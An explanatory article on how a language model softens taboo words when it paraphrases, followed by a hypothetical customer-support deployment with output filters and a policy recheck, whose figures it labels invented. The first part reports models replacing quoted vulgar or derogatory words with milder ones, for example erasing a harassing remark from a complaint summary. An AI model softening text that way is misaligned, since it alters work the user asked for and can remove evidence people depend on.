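Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases without knowing which was which. Of the originals they rated taboo, 15.6% were still taboo after paraphrasing and 51.6% became informal. Of the derogatory originals, 37.9% stayed derogatory, while 87.1% of the formal ones stayed formal.

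The softening is real, although some of this drop could come from inconsistent rating, since a sentence mistakenly rated taboo would tend to get a milder rating the next time. Such mistakes should move sentences up about as often as down, but a statistical test showed that the movement was strongly one-sided. Ferrara and colleagues attribute the softening to safety training, but they did not compare the model with one that lacked such training, and any paraphrase has to replace some words. The data also mixes slurs with sexual terms, so it gives no rate for sexual language alone.

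Whether softening does harm depends on the task. One sentence in the data is a question, in vulgar slang, about the risk of catching HIV from oral sex, and a paraphrase with the clinical term keeps its meaning. But in a summary of a harassment complaint, replacing a quoted remark with "an inappropriate comment" removes the evidence. A translator or an editor of fiction would object to softening for similar reasons. A rough check is to count listed words automatically in the source and the output, then have a person read the pairs where the count falls sharply. This would miss softening that leaves the listed words in place.

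### A choice for a customer-support team

A hypothetical home-goods retailer uses gpt-oss-120b to answer questions and look up orders, and sends 200,000 replies a day. Its customers write in English and Spanish. The retailer has no reason to produce explicit text, so it doesn't need to check whether a customer asked for it. But it sells mattresses, bathroom fittings and menstrual cups, so it can't ban every word about bodies. The figures below are invented.

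The team starts with OpenAI's original weights because a merged or role-play version could have unwanted behaviors that a short trial would miss. It adds a grammar for order lookups that accepts only digits in the order field, and checks that the grammar permits every marker the model needs. It also blocks the polluted Chinese tokens. This has almost no effect on this retailer's service, but a shop with Chinese-speaking customers would have to review the list of tokens before blocking them.

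The team then filters the model's output. If one reply in 100,000 is explicit, the team can expect two a day, or 730 a year. A fast filter with 99% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate would flag those two and about 1,000 harmless replies each day. Replacing all of them with an apology would annoy far more customers than it protected, so the team has gpt-oss-safeguard recheck the flagged replies against a written policy that allows plain talk about products and health. This slower check delays only one reply in 200. If it clears 95% of the harmless replies it rechecks and flags 95% of the explicit ones, about 50 harmless replies and two explicit ones go to a human agent each day. Around 43 explicit replies a year would still reach customers.

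Before deciding whether to fine-tune, the team writes a few hundred innocent questions about beds, showers and lubricating oil that could be misread as sexual, and samples many replies to each. If any replies are sexual, it is worth fine-tuning the model on examples with plain answers. If none are, the team leaves the weights unchanged, since further training could weaken the model's existing refusals. Unlearning doesn't make sense here because the retailer isn't worried about people who deliberately try to get erotica from the model.

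Even if a pre-launch test of 3,000 replies found no explicit ones, there could still be up to 200 a day after launch, so most of the measuring has to happen then. In a month, the agents would confirm about 56 explicit replies among six million, enough to estimate the rate to within about 27% either way once the team corrects for those the filters miss. The team can estimate how many are missed by running a few hundred known explicit replies through both filters, including some in Spanish and some with a single explicit phrase inside a long, ordinary answer.
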